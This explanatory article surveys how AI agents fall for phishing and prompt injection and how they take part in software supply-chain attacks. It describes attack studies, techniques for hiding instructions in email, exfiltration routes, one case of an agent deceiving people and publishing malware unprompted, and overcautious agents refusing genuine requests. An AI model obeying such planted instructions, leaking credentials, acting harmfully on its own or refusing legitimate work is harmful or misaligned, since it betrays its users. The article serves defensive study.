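# AI Agents as Targets and Tools of Social Engineering and Software Supply-Chain Poisoning

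## What agents, social engineering and supply-chain poisoning are

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. People use agents to answer mail, file expenses, write programs and install software. An agent often holds passwords and constantly reads text from strangers, which exposes it to two kinds of attack that are older than language models. Social engineering is deceiving a person or an agent into doing harm, instead of breaking software. Supply-chain poisoning is putting malicious code into something that others install or build on. Agents can also carry out both kinds of attack, mostly on behalf of human attackers but in a few cases without being asked.

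### The loop, the model and the harness

A bare language model takes in a text and returns a continuation. It "never acts on its own" (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions. It keeps a history that begins with the user's task and sends it to the model with a list of available tools. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, for example to open a web page or run a command, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends everything to the model again. A reply with no tool request counts as the final answer and ends the loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) gives the full loop of a research prototype in 18 lines of code.

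*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a user asking an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and files the claim in the company's expense system. The system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent does not have the limit, so it may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, and then continue based on what it finds there. A message from the expense system prompted this unscripted step. An attacker who can write what a tool returns can therefore influence what the agent does next.

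The harness determines much of an agent's behaviour, including which tools are available, how much of each result reaches the model, and which actions need the user's approval. Gui notes that coding agents commonly ask before they access files outside their working folder or run a command that is not on an approved list. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one model under 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code, on 50 bug-fixing tasks. Later releases consumed nearly twice as much text and made nearly twice as many tool calls, without fixing significantly more bugs. The study concerned cost and quality, but a model's attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) also depends on the harness, so it may not hold after an update.

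Definitions of "harness" still vary. Anthropic uses the word for the instructions and guardrails around the model and counts the tools and the environment separately, while United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes all the surrounding software and its configuration. The broader definition is more useful for security because any of these parts could let an attacker's action through.

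### Instructions and outside material in one stream

At every turn the harness sends the model the whole history, which consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the model's earlier reasoning, and each tool call and its result. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how the model receives all of this as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Tags mark the source of each part of the stream, and each source is supposed to have a different level of authority. The system prompt takes priority over the user's instructions. The model should treat tool output, which includes every web page and email the agent opens, as information rather than as instructions to follow.

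Those tags work only as far as the model follows them. Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which attackers broke into websites by typing commands in the database language SQL into ordinary form fields. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models do not allow the same fix. Inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts what comes next from everything so far, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions. This makes it possible for an agent to follow instructions that someone has planted in material it reads, which is called prompt injection. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody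 will ever prevent it as thoroughly as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) ranks the sources of an agent's input by how much the agent should trust them: first the developer, then the business that deploys the agent, then the user, and last the environment (web pages, files and messages). According to Chu, most agents in effect reverse this order and treat input from the environment as authoritative.

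### Social engineering and phishing

Fraudsters and spies have used social engineering for centuries, as IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* notes, and it became prominent in computer security with the networks of the 1990s and 2000s. The glossary entry *social engineering* from NIST, the US standards institute, gives several definitions. The narrow ones cover tricking someone into revealing information such as a password; a wider one adds gaining a person's trust to commit fraud or get unauthorised access. Phishing is social engineering through fake messages or web pages, such as the authentic-looking emails NIST describes, which ask for information or lead to a fake website. The attacker usually wants a credential, meaning a password, key or token that grants access to an account or system.

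Phishing worked without AI. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 22 university students and staff a series of websites and asked which were fakes. The participants knew they were looking for fakes, which should have made them harder to fool than ordinary users. They still got 40% of the answers wrong on average, and good phishing sites fooled 90% of them. The researchers name three causes. Many people do not know how web addresses and security certificates work. Attackers copy logos and layouts exactly, or swap one letter in an address. And people seldom visit a page with security in mind; 23% of the participants never looked at the address bar or the browser's other signals.

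*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, which used messages written by human experts. From July 2019 to October 2020, 14,733 employees of one company each received eight simulated phishing emails. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and 4.14% of the emails led them to do something dangerous, such as entering a password. Over the 15 months, 32.1% of the employees clicked at least once and 25.4% took at least one dangerous step. An attacker who needs to fool only one employee can therefore succeed even if each message is unlikely to work.

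Dhamija and colleagues cite an experiment in which 72% of users responded to a phishing email that appeared to come from a friend, compared with 16% when the sender was unknown. Many such attacks also exploit people's willingness to help or their fear of punishment, according to TechTarget's *What are social engineering attacks?* Deception remains a common way to gain access. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. People's actions played a part in 62% of them, and 16% were classified as social engineering.

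### How a package reaches its users

Programmers assemble most of their software from packages, which are units of reusable code. The packages a program needs are its dependencies. A package's maintainer, the person with the right to approve changes and publish new versions, keeps the source code in an online repository. Outsiders propose changes as pull requests, which the maintainer accepts or rejects. An automated process called the build turns the source code into the file that users will install. The maintainer then uses a credential to upload that file to a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. When a developer requests the package by name, an installer downloads it and all its dependencies.

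Malicious code can enter at each of these steps. An outsider can hide it in a pull request that looks useful, which the maintainer may then accept. GitGuardian's *Supply Chain Security* describes the "hypocrite commits", with which researchers tried to get deliberate vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel as ordinary contributions. Maintainers now also have to review pull requests from agents. Ben Sghaier and colleagues cite a count of more than 456,000 from five coding agents in six months.

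A compromised build is harder to spot because the source code stays clean and reviewers find nothing wrong. At the software company SolarWinds, attackers planted a program on the build system that inserted a backdoor into the product as it was being built (Puzzle ITC, 2025). Attackers can also skip the earlier steps and steal the credential for publishing the software. The attackers of Codecov, which makes software testing tools, used leaked credentials to upload a malicious version to the place where customers downloaded the real one.

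The attacker can also leave the real package alone and publish another under a lookalike name, which is called typosquatting. DevGuard's *What is Supply Chain Security?* gives the example of "reac-dom", which imitates the popular "react-dom". Typosquatting is similar to phishing because it relies on a developer not noticing the difference. In a related attack, dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a package to a public registry under the same name as a company's private package, hoping the company's build system will install the public one.

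The date-formatting package has its own dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. SLSA, a framework for supply-chain security, labels the points of attack from A to I and notes that every dependency has its own set. A dependency can also be trustworthy for many versions and then turn malicious in a minor update, which Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) call particularly devious in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*.

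A poisoned package can cause harm before anyone uses it. Some packages need a preparation step on the user's machine, for instance to compile a part written in C, so installers let packages include scripts that run during installation. For years npm ran these scripts automatically for every package it fetched, including dependencies of dependencies that the user had never heard of. Nesbitt (2026), in *npm's defaults are bad*, points out that very few packages need install scripts, and describes how an attacker used one in March 2026 against axios, a package for sending web requests. The attacker published a harmless package, added malicious code in a new version eighteen hours later, and made a compromised release of axios depend on that version. Installing that release put a remote-control program on the user's machine.

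GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced the end of that default. From version 12, npm runs a dependency's scripts only if the project allows them. Robert, who checked the dates in the registry, puts the release at 8 July 2026. Earlier versions still run the scripts unless someone turns them off. Code that does not run at installation can also run later, when a program first uses the package.

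### Three roles for an agent

An agent can stand in three different places in such an attack.

| Role of the agent | Example |
|---|---|
| Victim | An agent with the job of summarising a web page uploads its user's file of secrets to a stranger, in a test by Ye and colleagues. |
| Attacker's tool | Attackers use AI to orchestrate an espionage campaign, in a case that Anthropic disclosed and Chu cites. |
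| Attacker on its own initiative | An agent deceives people or publishes malware though nobody told it to, as in a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported. |

The agent's role determines who can stop the harm. When an agent is deceived, its user wants to prevent the harm and may catch it at an approval prompt. When the user is the attacker, that prompt offers no protection, and the company that supplies the model or the intended victims have to notice. When an agent causes harm on its own initiative, the user is honest and there is no outside attacker, so a search for planted instructions will find nothing. These cases can look alike from the outside. Vyskočil and colleagues remark that an agent serving its user loyally and one acting as a backdoor are technically the same and differ only in the intentions behind them.

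### Credentials as the link

A coding agent on a developer's laptop has the same access rights as the developer. Vyskočil and colleagues warn that it can therefore read and use the developer's secrets and logins. If the developer maintains a package, one of those secrets may be the token that publishes it. An attacker who tricks the agent into sending out that token can release a poisoned version under the maintainer's name, which then goes to everyone who updates. Some of those updating will be other people's agents, which can install dependencies without asking.

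Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges gets to act for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In the test by Ye and colleagues, the attacker needed only to control the text of one web page and didn't need access to the victim's machine. The agent had a command line and access to the file of secrets, and it carried out the rest of the attack.

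A poisoned package can also steal credentials by searching the machine it is installed on for keys. A machine that runs an agent has at least one key worth stealing, the one for the paid AI service behind the agent. Vyskočil and colleagues report that the attack on LiteLLM, a Python package, targeted such keys in March 2026. According to Robert, the Shai-Hulud worm, a self-spreading program, stole secrets from automated jobs on GitHub and then compromised dozens of packages from the AntV project. Attackers can thus use stolen keys to poison more packages. Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that developers must hide a key "from precisely that software component that is supposed to use it", which rules out the common practice of leaving keys in a file where the agent works.

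## How agents fall for false but plausible requests

An attacker can ask an agent directly for what they want, using something such as a login box, an email from a supposed colleague or one extra field at the end of a form. Unlike a prompt injection, the request contains no hidden command, so a filter that searches for such commands won't detect it. *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), a report from the data-security company Varonis, explains that defenders examine what the agent reads to guard against prompt injection, but for this kind of phishing they have to establish who is asking.

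### AgentBait: a false step in a real task

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied such attacks on web agents, which operate a browser for their user. They call the attack AgentBait. In one example, a user asks an agent to complete a customer survey. The page offers a prize draw and asks for a bank card number. The agent has the number, treats the field as part of the survey and fills it in.

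The study describes each case in four parts. The user provides a background (facts the agent can rely on) and a goal, and the page contains an inducement and an action the attacker wants. Two variables measure how well these parts fit together.

Environment consistency (α) measures whether the inducement is consistent with the background. It is 0 if the page contradicts something the agent knows, as when a bank's notice comes from a misspelled address and the background gives the correct one. It is 1 if nothing the agent knows contradicts the page, although the agent cannot confirm the page either.

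Intention consistency, written γ, compares the attacker's aim with the user's goal. It is −1 if they conflict, as when the user only wanted to read product reviews and the page asks for a home address. It is 0 if the action looks consistent but goes too far, as when the agent gives a card number to join a website that looks free. It is +1 if the task requires the action. The researchers count five of the six combinations of α and γ as attacks. They exclude α = 1 with γ = +1 because the agent is then doing what the user wanted and no known fact contradicts it.

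The inducements draw on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion. A page could imitate a trusted organisation or person, create urgency, state that most users had already agreed, promise a reward, or present the harmful step as the next part of the task. The attacker had one of four aims: a permission such as camera access, a malicious download, personal data such as an address, or sensitive data such as a card number. Combining the five inducements, four aims and five consistency patterns gave 100 cases. The researchers placed each case in five settings (online shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email), for a total of 500 tasks.

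The tasks ran on five ready-made web-agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o: Browser Use, Skyvern-AI, Agent-E, SeeAct and LiteWebAgent. An attack counted as successful if the agent's log contained the harmful action, such as typing in the test card number. On average, 67.5% of attacks succeeded. The rate was lowest on Skyvern-AI (62.6%) and highest on LiteWebAgent (72.0%), even though LiteWebAgent's own prompt told the agent to stay strictly within the task.

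| Does the page contradict known facts? | How does the requested action fit the user's goal? | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (α = 0) | Conflicts with it (γ = −1) | 53.4% |
| Yes (α = 0) | Seems to fit but goes too far (γ = 0) | 72.4% |
| Yes (α = 0) | Fits (γ = +1) | 81.0% |
| No (α = 1) | Conflicts with it (γ = −1) | 55.4% |
| No (α = 1) | Seems to fit but goes too far (γ = 0) | 75.2% |

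The attack success rate rose by about 20 points when the action no longer openly conflicted with the task's goal. Facts that exposed the page as false lowered it by only two or three points, so the agents apparently made little use of them.

Blending a step into the task worked best, succeeding in 76.0% of attacks, followed closely by forged authority (75.8%), then rewards (69.8%), social proof (65.2%) and urgency (62.6%). Among the attacker's aims, permission abuse succeeded most often, at 80.9%, and obtaining sensitive data least often, at 56.4%. The model explicitly refused in 72.4% of the failed attacks, most often when the attacker sought sensitive data. Its safety training seems to have covered card numbers much better than camera access or downloads.

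### Why the blended step and the forged authority worked

Two ablations, experiments that change one element and keep the rest the same, tested the two strongest inducements. In the first, the agent had to register for a course, and the last step of the form was a field that served the attacker. The attack succeeded in 55.0% of runs with no persuasive text. Adding a line that presented the step as the continuation of that registration raised the success rate to 78.4%, while a line naming a different course lowered it to 48.4%. A line that called the step optional raised it to 65.0%.

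In the second ablation, Wu, Hong and colleagues removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the forged-authority pages. Average attack success fell by 14.3%, and by 30.8% on Agent-E. In one task, Agent-E had justified the harmful step in its log as compliance with government regulations. Without the word "government" on the page, it warned against disclosing personal information. The researchers attribute this to training texts in which authoritative sources dominate, but their experiment does not test that explanation.

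The simple test pages might have made the attacks look easier than they are, so the researchers also cloned 26 real websites. They added a pop-up at the point where the agent would normally finish its task. They used only the two most effective inducements and tried to obtain permissions and personal data. The attack success rate was 12.4% lower than on the artificial pages, but much of the difference came from agents that got lost or clicked on the wrong element. When these failures were excluded, the success rate stayed above 70%. An agent that navigates real pages better could therefore be easier to attack, unless its judgement also improves.

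### SUPERVISOR: checking an action before it runs

The same team built a defence, SUPERVISOR, which sits between the model and the part of the harness that carries out the model's actions. Before the agent clicks or types, SUPERVISOR makes two checks, one for each variable.

The environment check extracts names, addresses and other facts from the background and compares them with the part of the page the agent is about to use. If the user asked for a reply to one address and the form would send it to a lookalike, the check flags the conflict. The intention check begins earlier and uses the user's request to set two limits, the riskiest kind of action the task needs (from browsing through downloads and authorisations to submitting content) and the most sensitive kind of data the agent may enter. SUPERVISOR blocks any action that exceeds either limit and records the reason. Both checks use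 language models for classification, because a "click" may start a download.

SUPERVISOR reduced the attack success rate by an average of 78.1% relative to undefended agents. AGrail, an earlier tool that also checks each action, reduced it by 63.9%, and safety instructions in the agent's prompt helped least. When the researchers tested SUPERVISOR with seven models on 100 of the tasks, between 16.6% and 18.2% of attacks still succeeded. The defence increased running time by 7.7%. On 500 harmless tasks, the completion rate fell from 81.7% to 79.0% with SUPERVISOR and to 72.4% with AGrail.

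These results probably overstate how well the defence works, because its two checks correspond to the two variables the team used to build its attacks. In at least one test, the background in the prompt also exposed the deception by stating that the real job application required no sensitive information, which few users would think to write down. SUPERVISOR sometimes failed when the user had only asked the agent to "complete the form", because it had to guess which data belonged in the form. The study leaves open how well the defence would withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

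### What newer agents refused and what they granted

GPT-4o was already an old model when the AgentBait study appeared. Several later tests used OpenClaw, an open-source platform launched in November 2025 that connects a language model to its user's messages, files and command line. In a test published in June 2026, Varonis gave an OpenClaw agent a mailbox full of invented business data and sent it four kinds of phishing email. Varonis tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and ran each scenario once with ordinary work instructions and once with an added instruction to watch for phishing and verify senders.

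The agent failed with both sets of instructions when someone posing as its team lead, "Dan", emailed from an outside Gmail account and asked for access to a test system during an apparent emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud keys, database passwords and server logins in plain text. It also sent a list of 247 corporate customers to an outsider who asked casually and claimed to be working from home.

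More conventional phishing was less successful. With the warning, the agent immediately blocked a fake gift-card offer. Without it, the agent opened the page and entered made-up credentials, and recognised the fraud only after the site rejected them. In the fourth test, a malicious application disguised as a timesheet tool asked for access through Google's genuine login process. The agent looked up where the login would lead, visited that address and stopped before giving consent. The agent was good at inspecting links but poor at verifying Dan's identity. Varonis found this weakness in both models, although GPT-5.4 was more reluctant to enter data on outside sites. Varonis does not report the number of runs, so its tests show that these failures happen but not how often.

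*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) found a similar split in a less scripted setting. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to mislead six OpenClaw agents that had email, a chat server and a command line. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. A Kimi agent refused when a stranger asked directly for the social security number in an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent all of it, including the number, a bank account and medical details.

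Another Kimi agent gave in to pressure. A researcher who was not its owner accused it of violating his privacy, said time was short and asked for a list of recent messages in a precise format. He received records of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. The Claude agents ran commands and transferred files for people other than their owner, but refused openly suspicious requests, such as one for their configuration files. One declined to arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed the owner's private email address. Shapira and colleagues were looking for possible failures and did not estimate how often they occur.

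Kirk and Daly (2026), of the identity-management company Okta, showed in *Phishing the agent* how an attacker can divide a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. Their test assumed that the attacker had already taken over the owner's Telegram account. The attacker persuaded the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to display an access token on the computer's screen by presenting this as safer than putting it in the chat. The attacker then reset the agent, which erased the conversation, and asked for a screenshot. The agent sent one that showed the token. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the messages came from the owner's account.

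Kirk and Daly also report that Claude models often noticed a malicious undertone, especially after repeated attempts, and refused to write code that would expose credentials. In another test, an agent handed over a token, then immediately warned that the user should revoke it. Their most extreme case involved hardly any deception. A small model without safety training, dolphin-mistral:7b, was asked to fill in an enquiry form on a mock pie shop's website and entered all its stored passwords and keys in the email address field.

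*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested six more recent models on rebuilt versions of 363 reported scam websites, each with a clear warning sign before the decisive step. GPT-5.6 Luna took that step on 11% of the sites and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 35%, with Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash in between. Overall, the agents completed 28% of the payment scams but only 2% of those aimed at obtaining credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. GPT-4o protected sensitive data only partially, while these newer models protected it well but were still vulnerable to payment scams.

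*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) found rates well above that 2% when the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. Agents leaked account data in between 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 76.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) of runs on unsafe pages. The rates were probably higher because the user had asked for the login and often only the web address was wrong. The figures also include pages with the correct address but no encryption, which nearly every model accepted more readily than any other kind of unsafe page. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 90.6% of runs on these unencrypted pages and in 9.4% of runs on pages with a misspelled address. When the agents only had to sort an inbox, leaks fell for every model, to 1.8% for both Claude models.

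### Do agents share human weaknesses?

Agents may have learned human gullibility from human texts, but Wu, Hong and colleagues are inconsistent about whether agents share human weaknesses. They write at one point that agents "inherit the same cognitive blind spots" as people, and at another that they "lack psychological weaknesses" and have structural flaws instead. On the structural account, an agent complies because it cannot tell who is asking and because it favours finishing the task. If agents are gullible in the way people are, authority and urgency should work on them, whereas if the structural account is right, a request that looks like ordinary work should succeed even without pressure.

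The authority ablation on GPT-4o supports the first account, as does the case of the researcher who hurried an agent into releasing 124 email records. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) found a different pattern in newer models. The six agents it tested caught every phishing email from older public collections. The researchers then had a model repeatedly revise its instructions for writing phishing emails, keeping each revision that fooled the target agent better. Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 missed many of the resulting emails and obeyed some of them, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still did well.

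Agents tended to miss emails that posed as the continuation of a shared task and to detect those that used authority and urgency. These correlations were weak, so the researchers also changed the emails directly. When they replaced the continuation with authority and urgency, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 100% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 67% to 100%. The batches were small, but detection would have fallen if the models deferred to pressure as people do. The models may have learned to treat overt pressure as a sign of phishing.

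The success of false continuations is harder to interpret. Consistency with earlier commitments is also one of Cialdini's principles, so this result could support the first account too. But the agents in that test saw only one email and had no mailbox to search, so they could not have checked whether the earlier exchange took place.

Agents rarely check a claim even when they can. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 played an impostor who messaged agents that had simulated payment, shopping and work accounts. The agents could test the impostor's story by calling a relative or looking up a record. On the Chinese-language tasks, eleven models verified an average of about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. Attacks succeeded against GPT-6 in 16.9% of tasks and against the small model Qwen3-8B in 84.3%. GPT-5.4 fell for 18.1% of the attacks in Chinese and 43.1% in English.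 GPT-6 was tested only in Chinese.

He and colleagues consider the chance to verify a request the main defence, because attacks succeeded much more often when the agent could not reach anyone to confirm the story. But in those tasks the impostor also knew far more about the victim, so either change could explain the increase. Verification also helps only if the agent acts on the result, and models that verified more claims were not always harder to deceive. DeepSeek-v4 verified the most claims (31.6%) but still fell for 75.0% of the attacks, while GPT-6 verified 13.8% and was the hardest to deceive, apparently because of its general caution.

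The agents' focus on completing the task explains more of their failures. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that agents had named a specific risk before going ahead in 45% of the runs in which a scam site succeeded. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models identified 97% of the scams, including nearly all of those that had deceived them. The people in Dhamija and colleagues' experiment did much worse at the same kind of task. The materials differ too much for an exact comparison, and *ScamWorld* had no human participants, but the agents' main problem does not seem to be recognising fraud. Like people, however, they can neglect security while busy with something else.

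Agents that voiced a concern but still proceeded usually cited the user's request as the reason. Some treated a spending limit as consent to a fee the user had never considered. Others, given the same kind of request, concluded that it did not cover the website's terms and stopped.

A reminder can help, as expected if attention to the task is the main problem. In tests with Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams cut deception by 24 points and completion on legitimate sites by three. Telling the agents that their payments were real changed almost nothing. But the similar warning in Varonis' test did not stop the agent from sending Dan the passwords. A general reminder may be enough when the page itself shows that something is wrong, but not when the only clue is the sender's identity.

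Giving agents a genuine address to check links against can reduce leaks. Ahmed and colleagues gave agents the real web address of each service and told them to compare it with the link. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more legitimate logins than before. Without such a reference, caution can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. When sorting an inbox, Claude Opus 4.8 had a leak rate of 1.8% but failed to complete 88.3% of the genuine requests. The agents also seldom avoided a phishing link by finding the genuine site themselves. When a phishing email concerned a real unpaid bill or account problem, and the agent's records contained the correct address, the best model, GPT-5-mini, reached the genuine site without leaking anything in only 27.7% of cases.

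## How hidden instructions in web pages and email take over an agent

A prompt injection is an instruction that gives an agent a different task, which the agent carries out as if its user had typed it. This differs from a fake login page or an email from someone posing as a colleague, which misleads the agent about the facts while it continues its user's task.

### From a stranger's text to the agent's action

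The attacker first has to put text where an agent will read it. If the target uses an email assistant, sending an email is enough, even if the target never opens it. eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* also lists calendar invitations, web pages and the descriptions attached to images. In code review, the attacker's instructions can arrive in a forged tool result.

The user then asks for a routine task, such as a summary of the morning's mail. The harness fetches the message and adds its text to the history. The model mistakes the hidden instruction for part of the task and requests a tool call, for instance to forward a file. The request doesn't show whether it originated with the user or the attacker, so the harness runs it with the user's access rights. According to Microsoft (2025), the damage can range from theft of the user's data to unintended actions with the user's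 credentials.

Attackers can hide instructions from human readers because a mail program does not display everything a message contains. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four techniques that the security company Barracuda encountered frequently: HTML comments, text made invisible by styling, Base64-encoded text, and zero-width characters. Some attackers use Unicode tag characters, which are invisible counterparts to ordinary letters and digits.

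Hidden instructions in an email fail if the software removes them before the model receives the text. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that this depends on how each tool extracts and prepares the email. Apollo Raines, who develops an AI code-review service, told Arntz that every vendor should strip hidden content but that each new encoding trick creates a new gap. Stripping hidden content also doesn't stop visible instructions, which users may miss because they use assistants to avoid reading the material themselves.

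### Why labels do not stop it

The harness labels outside text, but the model can ignore the label. Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking more from a passage's style than from its source. A model can therefore give a stranger's text some of the user's authority if the text reads like a user's request.

A stricter rule that the agent must never act on anything in outside material would prevent much of what people want from agents. Someone who tells an agent to follow the installation guide on a web page, or to do what Anna asks in her email, wants it to follow instructions that somebody else wrote. The model has to determine each time which sentences the user's request covers, and an attacker can write one that seems to be covered.

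Checking facts can expose a false request. In Varonis' test, the impostor "Dan" lied about who he was, and a phone call to the real Dan would have revealed the lie. Fact-checking is less useful against injected instructions, which may contain no false statements but come from someone with no right to give the agent orders. Attackers often combine deception with injection by disguising the instruction as a formatting rule or a system notice.

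### What an attacker needs to steal data

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

Suppose that Marta, who runs a small architecture practice, has an AI assistant that can read her whole mailbox and send mail for her. A stranger emails to ask about a kitchen extension. The email also contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to find the latest letter from Marta's bank and send it to an outside address. When Marta asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant sends the letter to that address and gives her an accurate summary that includes the stranger's enquiry.

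Marta could keep her private data out of the assistant's reach by giving it a separate mailbox for enquiries. The stranger's order would still arrive, and the assistant might still obey it, but it wouldn't find the bank letter. The separation protects only what Marta keeps out of that mailbox, so the stranger could still get other people's enquiries.

She could instead remove the outside text by letting the assistant read only mail from her two colleagues. The stranger's message would then not reach the model directly. But the assistant could no longer help with enquiries, and a colleague might still forward one that contains the hidden instruction.

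The remaining choice is to let the assistant read everything and send nothing. It might still look up the bank letter and quote it in the summary, but only Marta would see that. However, it is hard to find every way the assistant could send data out. If it can open web pages, it can include the letter's contents in the address it requests, and whoever runs that site can read them in the server's records. An image that loads automatically in the summary can leak data in the same way.

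Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a real product of this kind that lets an AI assistant read a user's mail and send from the user's account. The developer removed some tools instead of adding safeguards to them. The product also refuses to send to some addresses, depending on where the assistant saw them. In Marta's case, such a rule could block an address that appeared only in the stranger's message and still let her write to her clients.

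Removing one condition prevents theft but not other harms. Steve Wilson, a security specialist quoted by ReversingLabs, notes that an AI that only writes summaries can still give its user false information, omit facts or manipulate a decision.

### When the assistant deceives its own user

Even an assistant that cannot send anything can pass an attacker's message to its user. *ChatGPhish*, published by the identity-security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, demonstrated this on ChatGPT. The researchers added an instruction to the README, or introductory page, of a GitHub project. It presented a notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link to a site the researchers had chosen, as a compulsory part of the answer's format. When they opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it from there, ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then added the notice and link.

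The ChatGPT website made the deception more convincing in two ways. It made links from the summarised page clickable without showing their origin, and it automatically loaded images from that page. The researchers used an image to place a QR code in the answer. A user who scanned it would open the attacker's site on a phone, where the desktop browser's warnings and the password manager's address check do not apply.

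Loading any such image also sent the attacker's server the reader's IP address, browser type and the time of ChatGPT's answer. This could confirm that a particular target had read the page, but the demonstration did not extract conversations or files. The same attack worked on an ordinary web page that the researchers hosted. Permiso names no model version and gives no success rate, so its report shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

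OpenAI receives reports of security flaws through Bugcrowd, a disclosure platform. It replied to Permiso's first report, from 29 April, that it could not reproduce the problem. Permiso sent a more detailed version on 1 May, which the Bugcrowd programme first classed as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an existing report. On 7 May Permiso asked for further discussion, and three weeks later it published its findings without mentioning a fix.

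Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes two related attacks on Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT in which the attacker's instructions were placed in a shared document or an email. In the first, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon, and the assistant answered with a web page it had generated to resemble an Amazon checkout. The page asked for an email address, password, shipping address and card details, and sent anything the user entered to the researchers' server. The attacker had decided in advance which details to ask for, but the assistant tailored the page to the user's request. For a banking question, it could have produced a page that looked like a bank's.

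In the second attack, the user asked for help with a finance report. While reading the material, the assistant also gathered what it knew about the user from its memory and connected services. In the demonstrations, this included a home address, a phone number, and the times the user usually visited a café and returned home. The assistant put the data into an HTML file and presented it as its answer. When the user opened the file, it sent the data to the researchers' server, so the assistant did not need to send anything itself.

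Radware reported the attack to Microsoft on 16 January 2026, and Microsoft passed the findings to the product team. OpenAI received a report through Bugcrowd on 31 January. Four days later, Bugcrowd told the researchers it was "Not Applicable". OpenAI held that the researchers had not shown how the attack differed from other ways of persuading a victim to process or open a malicious file. Radware replied that the victim starts the conversation, is waiting for an answer and receives the link from a trusted assistant. Radware got no further response in that thread, but when it later repeated its tests, the attacks no longer worked on either product.

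OpenAI was right that the victim still has to open a file and, in the first attack, type in the details. But the lure arrives in answer to the user's own question, so advice about unknown senders and unexpected messages does not cover it. That could make people easier to fool, as Radware argues, but the company did not test the attack on ordinary users.

### What turns up in real mail and on real websites

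In October 2026, *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had found a way around the guardrails of the agent Manus. Such demonstrations show weaknesses in products, but not whether criminals exploit them.

Some criminals have at least tried to manipulate AI assistants through email. On 7 October 2026, Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. Each email contained a password-protected attachment and its password, a combination that hinders security scans, along with a hidden instruction for the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. The sample passed reputation filters partly because it came from a public-sector domain. Arntz, writing for the security company Malwarebytes, explains that the attackers targeted the assistant because someone who sensibly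 ignored the email might see it again as a recommendation from their own assistant. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Barracuda's other examples include an invoice with hidden text telling an AI assistant to falsely list changing a supplier's payment details as a priority action in its summary. In a CV, hidden text told an AI screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. The CV example shows that an attacker needs only a document that an AI will read, not technical skill or a stolen account.

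*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), from the email-security company Sublime Security, describes a more elaborate case from 22 October 2026. Attackers sent invoices for about $88,000, mostly to financial controllers, in the name of the chief executive or co-founder of the recipient's company. An expiring discount added pressure. The message also contained an instruction, written in invisible tag characters, for any email agent to forward it and its PDF to what appears to be an accounts-payable address at the same company.

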